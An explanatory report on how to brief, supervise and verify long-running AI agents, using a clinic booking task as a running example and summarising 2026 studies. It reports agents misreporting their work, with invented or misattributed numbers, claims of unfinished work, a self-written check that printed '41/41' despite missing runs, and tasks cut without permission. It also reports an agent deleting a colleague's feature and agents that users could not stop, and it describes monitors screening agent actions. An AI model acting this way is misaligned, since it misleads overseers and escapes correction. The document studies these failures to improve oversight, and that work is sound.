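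When a task is missing details, agents that can ask questions recover part of the performance they lose. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks that leading models could already do, and gave the agents a simulated user to question. On 100 tool-using tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 100% to 47%, then rose to 78% when it could ask. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user ready to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. Its score rose by 26 points in the first case and 17 in the second. A manager who writes "only contact me in an emergency" should expect the agent to make more wrong guesses.

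Trying to settle every question before the run starts, as Nielsen recommends, catches some gaps, but many appear only once the work is under way. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put 1,131 gaps into 300 tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could only read the task.

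With complete information, four models solved 86–91% of this benchmark's database tasks and 67–85% of its software tasks. When they had to notice that information was missing and ask for it, they solved 5–39% of the database tasks and 1–9% of the software tasks. Ordinary work should go better, because the researchers kept only tasks that agents could almost never pass by guessing, and one unresolved gap was enough to fail. The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, which raised its success rate, so this weakness may shrink.

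The studies seem to disagree about whether a vague instruction is worse than none. Pu and colleagues noticed that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to guess confidently, while leaving the detail out could prompt a question. In AM-Bench, missing information did more damage than vague wording, but nobody answered the agents' questions. Once Huang and colleagues allowed for answers, agents did better with a missing goal (36.6%) than with a vague one (31.6%). If someone is available to answer, "ask me which dates to use" is probably a better instruction than "use suitable dates".

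### What OpenAI's engineers wrote instead of code

An agent can get much of what it needs to know from its surroundings instead of the prompt. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that set out to build a software product without writing any code by hand. The team started in August 2025 with three engineers and an empty repository, and later grew to seven engineers. In five months, Codex produced about a million lines of code, and Lopopolo estimates the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

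Progress was slow at first. Lopopolo attributes this to an "underspecified" environment rather than a lack of ability in Codex. The agent didn't have the tools or structure it needed to work towards broad goals. When it failed, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex add it.

The engineers wrote prompts instead of code, dividing large goals into small pieces and turning users' feedback into acceptance criteria. They set rules for how parts of the program could depend on each other, and had Codex build automatic checks to enforce them. The checks' error messages included instructions for fixing the fault. The engineers moved knowledge from chat threads and people's heads into files in the repository, because an agent can't follow a decision it can't read. They also gave Codex access to the program's timing data, so they could ask for a service that starts in under 800 milliseconds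 and the agent could measure whether it had succeeded.

This is one team's account of its own product, and the team's company sells Codex. Lopopolo warns against assuming that others would get the same results without a similar investment. At one stage, the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor output. A clinic wouldn't do all this for a five-day job, but it could give the agent two pages on how its booking system works and which patients need particular care.

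The person who assigns a task may write only a small part of the agent's instructions. They may type one sentence, while most of the instructions come from files and checks that colleagues prepared months earlier. If one of those files is wrong, the person who typed the sentence may not be to blame.

### When the brief goes out of date

A longer brief can be worse than a short one. The OpenAI team first tried putting all its guidance into one large file. The file left the agent less room for the task, and people stopped maintaining it, so the agent couldn't tell which rules still applied. Lopopolo writes that such a manual "rots instantly". The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that pointed to other documents, and had an agent regularly check for pages that no longer matched the code.

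A brief can also go out of date during a single run. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saved agents' work partway through a programming task and continued it twice, once with nothing changed and once after a relevant change, such as to the code, the tools or the goal. All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67% to 25%. When the change made the agent's earlier evidence obsolete, no system succeeded at any task both with and without the change.

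In one case, a colleague added a feature while GPT-5.6 Sol was working. The agent used the feature and then deleted it. All 39 of the original tests still passed, because they were written before the feature existed and couldn't have covered it.

A task description is more useful if it separates lasting instructions from details that may change. The clinic's purpose and its limits on treating patients unfairly should stay the same for all five days. Facts such as opening hours and bus routes need a date and a source the agent can recheck, especially before it does anything irreversible. The person setting the task can also leave some matters open until a checkpoint, much as the parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate. But agents handle changes badly, so if the goal changes on the third day, it may be worth stopping the run and starting again from the last sound result.

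### The clinic's brief, rewritten

The manager could replace "reduce missed appointments" with this:

| Part | Line in the brief |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help more patients attend the care they need. Filling empty slots is not a substitute. |
| Deliverable | A plan with up to three changes, and a reminder system that works on a copy of the booking data. |
| Constraints | Do not double-book, delay, cancel or refuse an appointment because a patient seems likely to miss it. |
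| Permissions | Read two years of records, with names removed and a note of each patient's transport. No access to the live calendar and no way to contact patients. |
| Budget | Five days and $1,000 of computing. Report your definitions and assumptions at the end of the first day. |
| Acceptance tests | Count missed appointments by patient and reproduce last year's total of 4,800. Send the correct reminder to all 200 test patients and none to those who have opted out. Show the expected effect of each change on patients with poor transport. |
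| Stopping conditions | Stop when the tests pass, when the budget runs out, or if the records are too incomplete to use. "No change is worth making" is an acceptable result. |
| Refer back | Ask before changing a definition or proposing different treatment for any group. While waiting, work on something that does not depend on the answer. |
| Owner | The practice manager until 8 p.m. and the deputy overnight, both by phone. Either can stop the run. |

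Counting by patient means the agent gains nothing from double-booking, because 4,800 patients still miss their appointments however it arranges the slots. The constraint also forbids double-booking, and if the agent overlooks both lines, it still can't reach the live calendar. The manager needs this overlap because each line could fail separately. For instance, counting by patient wouldn't stop the agent from refusing appointments to people who often miss them.

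None of the tests requires the agent to show that attendance has improved, because five days is too short to tell. Patients miss about 92 of the clinic's roughly 770 weekly appointments, and that number would typically vary by about nine through chance alone. An agent told to prove an improvement by Friday could only report a chance change or alter the measure. The tests cover what the agent can produce by then, and the clinic will have to judge the effect on attendance over the following months.

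A stated purpose also gives the agent better options, such as suggesting telephone consultations or appointment times that fit the bus timetable. If these changes reduced missed appointments among patients with poor transport from 30% to 20%, another 800 appointments a year would go ahead (8,000 × 10%).

The new brief still doesn't forbid reminders at five in the morning, or messages that reveal a diagnosis to a relative who shares the phone. Since the agent can't contact anyone, such mistakes would stay in the test system, where an assessor could find them.

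### Who answers for a gap

The task-giver is responsible for a wrong goal, and for leaving out a limit if a competent person in the same position could have foreseen the need for it. Overbooking is a common response to missed appointments, so the clinic's manager should have considered it. The manager may not have known that patients with poor transport missed 30% of their appointments, but could have foreseen without that figure that an agent with access to the live calendar might change it.

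Some gaps are much harder to foresee. A fault in the booking software might send real messages from what everyone believes is a test copy. The manager who wrote the brief may then deserve no blame, but the clinic must still contact the patients and fix any problems the messages caused.

A task-giver can also reasonably expect an agent that finds a gap in its instructions to look for the answer in the records available to it. If the answer isn't there, the agent should ask before doing anything that is hard to undo. For smaller matters, it can make a cautious assumption and record it where the assessor will see it. The checkout agent should have read the payment logs before adding a second charge. But a task-giver can't expect an agent to discover a promise that the manager made to a patient by telephone and never wrote down.

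An agent can't bear the consequences of falling short of this, so people have to answer for that failure too. The developer largely determines how readily the agent asks questions, and the deploying organisation chooses the agent and its harness. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* reports that one model asked questions in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, another harness. If the clinic's supplier had picked a harness in which the agent rarely asks questions, the manager's instruction to "ask before changing a definition" might have had little effect, and the supplier would have to explain that choice.

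## Supervising while the agent works

An instruction in the brief such as "ask before changing a definition" only helps if somebody answers the agent's questions. During the run, somebody also has to check the work early enough to correct it, notice trouble the agent hasn't reported, and stop the run if necessary. A practice manager doesn't have to watch a screen for five days to do this, and can go home at eight if a competent deputy takes over. If nobody takes over, the manager has decided, perhaps without noticing, to let the agent run unsupervised.

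People supervise agents in four main ways, and most runs mix them.

| Method | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Hours of clicking, and an idle agent whenever the person is away | The person approves without reading |
| Hold planned checkpoints | Time to read each report | An error spreads before the next report |
| Answer the agent's questions | Somebody has to stay reachable | The agent doesn't realise it should ask |
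| Watch and step in | Attention, mostly spent on work that is going well | The person misses the problem, sees it too late or can't stop the agent |

Suppose the clinic's agent takes 6,000 actions in five days. If the manager needs 20 seconds to read and approve each one, the approvals take more than 33 hours, which is most of a working week. If ten of the actions would do harm, the manager has to catch one in every 600, and few people would still be reading carefully by the third day.

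Checkpoints take much less of a person's time. Reading five reports, at half an hour each, takes two and a half hours. But if the agent reports every 24 hours and is equally likely to go wrong at any time, it will build on an error for 12 hours, on average, before anyone can see it. An early first checkpoint therefore makes sense, especially as Gulati and colleagues found that correcting an agent late can help far less than correcting it early.

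### How people supervised agents in the winter of 2025–26

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes in detail what people did that winter. It covers millions of interactions, some in Claude Code and others through Anthropic's public API, which companies use to build their own products on Claude. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but on the API they could see only separate tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending an email.

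Anthropic measured how long Claude worked in each turn, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic therefore thinks the rise partly reflects users' growing trust and ambition, and that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

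A three-day run is 96 times as long as even a 45-minute turn. Models have also improved a great deal since then, so these figures are better evidence of how people's habits change than of how long agents work now.

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user turns this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used Claude Code about ten times. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each action in advance, which leaves them little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

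This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more than most from the start. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

On the API, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler, where the agent had more to decide. This may be because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. Experienced users might also bring more of the complex work. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

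The study also looked at why Claude stopped working and why people interrupted it. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
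| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. An agent that stops when it is unsure can partly make up for a supervisor's inattention. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments, and the data can't show how often it should have asked but didn't.

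The reasons people gave for interrupting an agent also suggest what is lost when nobody supervises a run. Nearly a third of interruptions gave the agent missing information or corrected something it had got wrong. Another 17% dealt with an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Without those interruptions, an agent left running on Friday night could have achieved nothing by Monday.

Later figures suggest that people still had a large part in the work. Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. OpenAI found interventions in over half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If half of such tasks need no help, a run made up of five of them has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of needing none. This estimate is rough, because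 some interventions may have been unnecessary and newer agents may need fewer, but anyone planning a run of several days should still expect to have to help.

### Why people miss rare failures

In "Ironies of automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described two problems with asking people to supervise machines. Engineers automate the routine part of a job and leave a person to take over when the machine fails. But people learn to handle failures by doing the routine work, so automation takes away the practice they need. Supervisors also have to watch for failures that hardly ever happen, and Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive in such conditions for more than about half an hour.

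*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises what researchers have found since. Reliable automation makes people complacent, so they monitor it less and lose track of what it is doing. They may also defer to its recommendations instead of looking for evidence themselves. Improving an agent can therefore make people worse at supervising it. One of the 12 AI users interviewed for the paper said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked.

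The researchers then had 36 people use a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it was wrong and visibly failed the automatic checks, and in the last two it was wrong but passed them. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

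In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required checks, but their extra checks were often too general. In one task, the code added up a member's bills and ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, people produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

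People who described themselves as advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, and beginners fixed 17%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. If this holds elsewhere, the clinic should choose a supervisor who knows the booking system well, even if a colleague has more experience with agents.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second result comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits what Bainbridge and later researchers would predict.

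The experiment may make supervision look better than it is, because two thirds of the tasks contained a defect. Somebody who has watched an agent work correctly for two days has much less reason to suspect the next result. On the other hand, the tasks had low stakes, and one participant said they would have checked more if the work had been serious. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Differences between the tasks don't explain the improvement, though practice may. A company could similarly show its supervisors mistakes from earlier runs.

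A person who is watching an agent closely may still be unable to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and agents, includes incidents where agents completed consequential actions faster than anyone could reasonably react. In other incidents, the user's objection reached the agent, but the user still didn't regain control. An off-switch should therefore cut the agent's access to other systems rather than rely on the agent to obey a message.

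Some errors produce no obvious sign for a supervisor to react to. An agent from Lovable, whose product builds software from written requests, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so that it blocked legitimate users and admitted everyone else. Nothing in building or publishing caught the error. More than 170 applications were published with it, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

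### One person and many agents

At OpenAI, a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once and must divide their attention among them. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani calls the most automated version of this "management by exception", in which software continuously assigns work to agents and a person steps in only when something fails.

People can see little of the work while agents are doing it, as Anthropic's figures for August 2026 show. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. An automated system screened every action before it took place and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 that month.

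A second system reviews what agents have already done. IT之家 reports that the system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that about 50 with the highest priority go to a human. If people reviewed all 100,000 at 15 minutes each, the work would occupy more than 600 full-time staff. Some automatic sorting is therefore unavoidable at this scale, and the important human decisions are what the system should look for and how serious a case must be before a person sees it.

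The low numbers don't show whether the sorting works. Reviewers who read only the top 50 can tell whether those cases were serious, but they learn nothing about cases the system ranked too low or never flagged. Also reading random transcripts would reveal common failures but not rare ones. If one transcript in 10,000 contains a serious problem, a random sample of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of including one. A better test is to plant transcripts with known problems and see whether they reach a human.

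The amount of review an agent needs can also be hard to predict from its success rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review on 39.2% of its work and the other on 29.6%. Over 1,000 tasks, a company that chose the first system would pay for 96 more reviews.

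Agents may also become harder for companies to watch. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people and automated monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening.

### Should rules require approval of every action?

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes. It says such a rule would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but its argument fits the evidence on attention. Somebody who approves 6,000 actions is unlikely to examine them all, and may later take the blame for decisions they barely looked at.

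There is still a good case for approval. It comes before the action, so it can prevent harm that happens too quickly for anyone to interrupt. It also leaves a record that inspectors can check. The standard of being "able to intervene" is much vaguer, and a company might claim to meet it by giving an off-switch to someone who is asleep. As *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out, people have to be able to find unwanted behaviour as well as react to it.

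The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues weakens both positions. Its participants could inspect, test and change everything and still confidently handed over faulty code, so a chance to intervene isn't enough. A record of approvals isn't good evidence of supervision either. When participants fixed a hidden defect, they spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, and a log of clicks wouldn't record that.

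A rule could instead require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its API sample were irreversible. At that rate, the clinic's manager would have 48 approvals instead of 6,000, which would take four hours at five minutes each. The true number could be quite different, because the sample was mostly from other kinds of work and Claude judged each action in isolation. Some actions also become irreversible with time. For example, the agent can restore a cancelled appointment the same evening, but not after the patient has missed it.

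For everything else, a regulator could test whether people are able to intervene. An inspector could raise an unannounced false alarm during a run and measure how long it takes for the agent to stop. This would be harder to fake than a log of approvals. The inspector would also have to plant errors, because the false alarm wouldn't show whether supervisors notice real problems. Requiring approval for irreversible actions and using tests like these for the rest seems better than a general rule of either kind.

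### When the run outlasts the shift

OpenAI has a monitor for long-running agents that can pause a session if the agent seems to be getting around a limit. OpenAI says it then alerts the user, who decides whether the work should continue. If the alert arrives at night, someone with the authority to decide has to be awake or willing to be woken.

Under the clinic's brief, the manager is in charge until 8 p.m. and the deputy overnight, and either can stop the run. The brief doesn't specify who can restart the run, answer the agent's questions, give it more access or increase its budget. Suppose the agent asks at 11 p.m. whether a late cancellation counts as a missed appointment. The deputy may have a sensible opinion, but the answer would affect nearly everything the agent has done.

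The manager could reasonably let the deputy stop the run for any reason and answer questions the manager has already settled in writing. Changes to the goal, budget or permissions can wait until morning, while the agent works on something else. The clinic might lose nine hours of agent time to a false alarm, but letting a harmful run continue is usually much worse. The manager should tell the deputy this in advance, so that fear of looking foolish doesn't discourage them from stopping the run.

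Stopping isn't always safe, though. If the payroll agent stops after moving 2,000 of the 4,000 employees' records, both systems may be incomplete. Before the run, the task-giver should plan points where the agent can stop safely and make sure somebody can restore the last good version. If nobody can supervise the agent overnight, the company should pause it at the end of the day or restrict it to work that is easy to undo.

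Only one person should be in charge at a time. If the manager and the deputy both receive the alerts, each may assume that the other is dealing with them. The manager should therefore stay in charge until the deputy has read the handover note and agreed to take over. On Wednesday evening, the note might say:

| What the deputy needs | Line in the note |
|---|---|
| State of the work | The reminder system passes 180 of 200 test cases. I ran the tests myself. The agent reports that it has reproduced last year's total, but I haven't checked. |
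| Decisions made | Cancellations on the day count as missed, because we can rarely refill the slot. |
| Open questions | The agent wants to know whether to leave out patients who have moved away. Leave this for me. |
| Recent changes | The supplier updated the booking software at 3 p.m., so our test copy may be out of date. |
| Reasons to stop | Any attempt to open the live calendar, or any message to a real patient. |
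| How to stop | Disable the agent's account. The last good copy is from 6 p.m. |
| What happens next | The agent reports at 6 a.m. Call me before then if it has affected any patients. |

The note should separate what a person checked from what the agent reported. Otherwise the deputy may pass on the agent's claim about last year's total as a fact, and by Friday everyone may believe somebody verified it. The agent can draft the note, since it has the full record of the run, but the manager still has to correct it and say which parts they have confirmed.

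A five-day run with a day shift and a night shift has nine handovers. If people pass on a warning 95% of the time, one from the first shift has a 63% chance of reaching the last (0.95⁹). The clinic should keep decisions and warnings in one file that each person adds to, so that nobody has to rewrite them from memory. Before the manager goes home, the deputy should also log in and find the control that disables the agent's account.

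## Checking that the work is what the agent says it is

On Friday evening the clinic's agent reports that it has finished. It writes that the reminder system passes all 200 test cases and that its count of last year's missed appointments comes to 4,800, as the brief required. The practice manager, who is now also the assessor, has to check that the agent did these things and that the results are correct before considering whether the work is worth using.

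An agent can honestly report a wrong result, for example after counting the appointments with a faulty query, or it can give a correct result and misreport how it got it. The brief gave the total as 4,800, so the agent could repeat that number without counting anything, and a manager who only compared the two numbers would be satisfied. The manager might then trust the agent's other counts, which have no known answer. Asking for monthly totals would have been a better test, because those twelve figures weren't in the brief.

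### Fifteen research problems with no answer key

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents reported about long research tasks with the code and logs they left behind. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. As far as they knew, nobody had published these studies, so with no correct answer to mark against, the scientists set conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet.

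Nine agents attempted each task, producing 135 papers. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification of all the conditions. It had internet access and no time limit, and it had to submit its code and logs with the paper. When an agent stopped, the researchers' software restarted it, for up to five rounds, until it judged its work complete. The runs took about 14 hours on average, less than a days-long run, but they already generated far more activity than most assessors would read through.

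The judge then graded each paper on three sets of criteria, grading each set separately. A paper counted as valid only if it met every criterion in all three sets.

| Gate | What the paper has to show | Papers that met every criterion | Papers that met at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Its claims match the code and logs, and nothing is invented or impossible to verify | 21 | 31 |
| Completeness | The agent supplied everything the task required, including its records | 1 | 15 |
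| Sufficiency | The work meets the standard the scientist set | 0 | 12 |

No paper passed all three. Among the 114 that failed on integrity, the most common faults were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and claims of work the agent never completed (68).

Requiring agents to meet every criterion is harsh. Each paper had about 18 integrity criteria, so an agent that met each one 95% of the time would pass only about 40% of the time (0.95¹⁸). GPT-6 Astra met 98% of its integrity criteria and still failed the gate on four of 15 papers. But the strict rule doesn't explain most of the failures, because six of the nine agents had no paper that met even 90% of the integrity criteria.

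The researchers also read the records of 64 randomly chosen runs and found that the agent judged its own work too leniently in 58. In 34 runs the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and carried on anyway, and in 21 it cut down the task without permission.

In one of these runs, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of model at two settings, but its program for launching the experiments left out all four tests at one of the settings. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had run, but took the list of expected experiments from the launcher instead of the original plan. The second program therefore printed "41/41" even though four planned experiments were missing. The agent relied on that figure in its later reviews, and an assessor who asked for proof of completion would have received the same output.

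### Which verdicts came from people

Most of the headline results come from an AI judge.

| Verdict | Who reached it |
|---|---|
| What a good paper must do | The scientists, who made 112 edits to drafts by Claude Opus 5 |
| How many papers passed each gate | GPT-6 Astra, which graded every paper four times; a criterion counted as met if at least three gradings agreed |
| Whether agents checked themselves too leniently | The researchers, reading run records |
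| Whether a sample of papers followed the proposed direction, and how good they were | The scientists who wrote the original papers |

Lee and colleagues tested the AI judge against the scientists' opinions. The judge and the scientists agreed on all 41 points about whether a paper had followed the proposed direction. Where the criteria covered a scientist's comment, they agreed on 83% of the major weaknesses and 64% of the comments on scientific quality. But the scientists reviewed papers rather than run records, so this comparison hardly tests the integrity verdicts. It also doesn't show how the judge would treat an excellent paper, because none of the papers were excellent.

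GPT-6 Astra was also judging papers that it had written itself. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers for integrity. Claude passed 12, GPT-6 Astra had passed six, and the two disagreed on eight. Nobody has settled which judge was right. Both found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, so favouritism probably doesn't explain that result. The figure of 21 is one judge's count. It is much more certain that most papers failed, because even the more lenient judge failed 18 of the 30, and the sample deliberately included papers that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

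### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number that contradicts an agent's records may be a real value that the agent misattributed, rather than one it made up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for their sources in the agents' files. Forty-five were settings or other figures that weren't results. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 were real values from a different experiment, measure or run, and only six had no source. Misattributed values therefore accounted for 89% of the 53 unsupported numbers, or about 81% after the researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the sample.

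In one paper, the agent reported a fidelity (a measure of accuracy) of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the baseline method's score. In another, the only match for an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 was a log line showing that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Other agents reported a standard deviation as an average, or the result of a single run as the average of several.

Someone who reads only the finished paper will almost certainly miss such errors. A fidelity of 0.9992 is plausible, and the paper doesn't show which method produced it. Errors in descriptions of the work are just as hard to notice. In one case, an agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 rounds when its logs showed 320.

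Searching the agent's files for the number doesn't help either, because a misattributed number is usually there. This simple search accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a program that also looks at the words around each number. It first finds every value in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper. Then it compares the wording in the paper with the label in the file:

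**score = shared words ÷ √(words in either × words in the claim)**

If the claim has six relevant words, the label has four and they share three, there are seven different words and the score is 3 ÷ √(7 × 6), or 0.46. The program requires a score of at least 0.12. Finally, to guard against a chance match in files full of similar figures, it repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers and certifies the original number only if that number scores higher than all of them.

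The researchers also gave an AI model the same evidence as the human annotators and asked it to judge each number.

| Method | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 100% | 94% |
| Program that compares the wording | 49% | 13% |
| AI model | 95% | 36% |

The program's certification is useful, since 78 of the 85 numbers it certified were right. But 80 of the 126 numbers it didn't certify also had proper support, so an assessor who treated "not verified" as "false" would accuse the agent unfairly most of the time. Combining the program with the AI model worked best. Among numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, both methods accepted the same 52, of which 51 were right.

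These are small samples from a single benchmark, and the annotators belonged to the research team. A certified number can also come from a badly designed experiment. Still, the result changes what an assessor should ask for, because they cannot check whether 0.9992 is right without knowing which run produced it.

### What a 99% detection rate covers

Each paper in *Into the Unknown* took about 14 hours to produce and about 28 minutes to grade automatically. A person could not have inspected the code and logs that quickly, which is a strong practical reason to let AI do more of the checking.

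Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) present the most encouraging evidence for this in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They had used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on the effects of government policies, and couldn't afford skilled reviewers for them all. They classified the errors such papers can contain and measured what share AI checkers found. Early reasoning models, about 18 months before, had found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

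The 99% figure is recall, the share of real errors that a checker finds. It applies to papers with one error each, of a type in the researchers' classification, and recall fell when a paper had several errors. This matters for long runs, because the papers that failed the integrity gate of *Into the Unknown* broke about four criteria each. The checkers' confidence scores were also too unreliable for deciding which papers a person could safely skip.

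Recall doesn't account for false alarms, so a checker that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall but be useless. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, does account for them. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so their precision figure and the 99% are for different checkers.

Suppose the payroll agent moved 4,000 employees' records and got 20 wrong. A checker with 99% recall would find about 20 of the errors. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the correct records, it would raise another 199 flags:

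3,980 × 5% = 199

Only about one flag in 11 would point to a real error. At five minutes each, the flags would take the accountant 18 hours to check, and he or she might well stop reading after the first 30 turned out to be false alarms. If the checker wrongly flagged only one correct record in 1,000, there would be four false alarms, and checking all the flags would take two hours.

Real checkers also raise many false alarms. *PROBE* (2026) compared an AI judge with human reviewers on whether agents had broken certain policies. The judge found 90% of the violations, but only 24% of its flags were correct. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools for finding invented citations and found that, if 2% of citations were invented, more than 19 in 20 flags from some tools would be false.

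A checker that finds nothing wrong also gives less assurance than it seems to. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI-assisted economic theory, points out that failing to refute a claim doesn't show it is correct, and that a checker would miss any error it shares with the agent. Using a model from a different developer as the checker might reduce this risk, but both models may have learned the same mistake.

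### Tying each claim to the run

An assessor's work would be much easier if the agent's report showed where everything came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents label their results clearly and insert numbers into the report directly from the result files, instead of retyping them. They think this would prevent most of the misattribution they found.

For the clinic, the links might look like this:

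| Claim in the agent's report | Evidence it should link to | What the manager can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Patients missed 4,800 appointments last year" | The query, the data it used and the output | Run the query again |
| "All 200 test patients got the right reminder" | The test log and the version of the test | Check that the agent didn't change the test |
| "I left out 310 patients who have moved away" | The rule for leaving them out and the list of patients | Decide whether the rule is fair |

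An agent may make decisions that it doesn't mention to the user. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, propose a way to find them. Ordinary software, with no AI model, divides the record of a run into small pieces and notes where each one came from. The software groups the pieces by what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it then told the user, and links related groups. An AI model reads this organised record and lists the decisions a person should verify, with the evidence for each.

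The study tested eight models on software tasks. One experiment changed how programs behaved in ways the existing tests didn't detect, such as scoring answers by similar meaning instead of an exact match. Another used real sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did, and checked whether a model could have pointed it out beforehand. Organising the record helped in most cases. But on the real sessions, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure, so a list like this would still leave out decisions that matter.

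If the agent writes its own log, a link from the report to the log shows only that the agent's two accounts agree, so the harness should record actions and outputs where the agent can't change them. The manager also has to open some of the links, because a report full of links can look well supported even if they lead to the wrong results.

### When a computer can check every step

Formal proof gives the strongest assurance available. In Lean, which OpenAI used to check its Navier–Stokes proof, both the theorem and the proof are written as code. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved. An author can mark a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but a finished proof may not contain this placeholder. Anyone can run the check again, so the assessor doesn't need to trust the agent's account.

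Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes a run that would have been almost impossible to check in any other way. The theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took Wiles about a year to repair. The published proof was 129 pages long.

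Over 11 days in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents turned a later, simplified version of that proof into 13 million lines of Lean. They proved about 30,300 smaller theorems and used 29,500 of them. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, and the run succeeded only after staff moved it to a platform that tracked which theorems depended on which. An Anthropic researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents what to do next, but the company reports no other mathematical input from people. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, states that the proof has no placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

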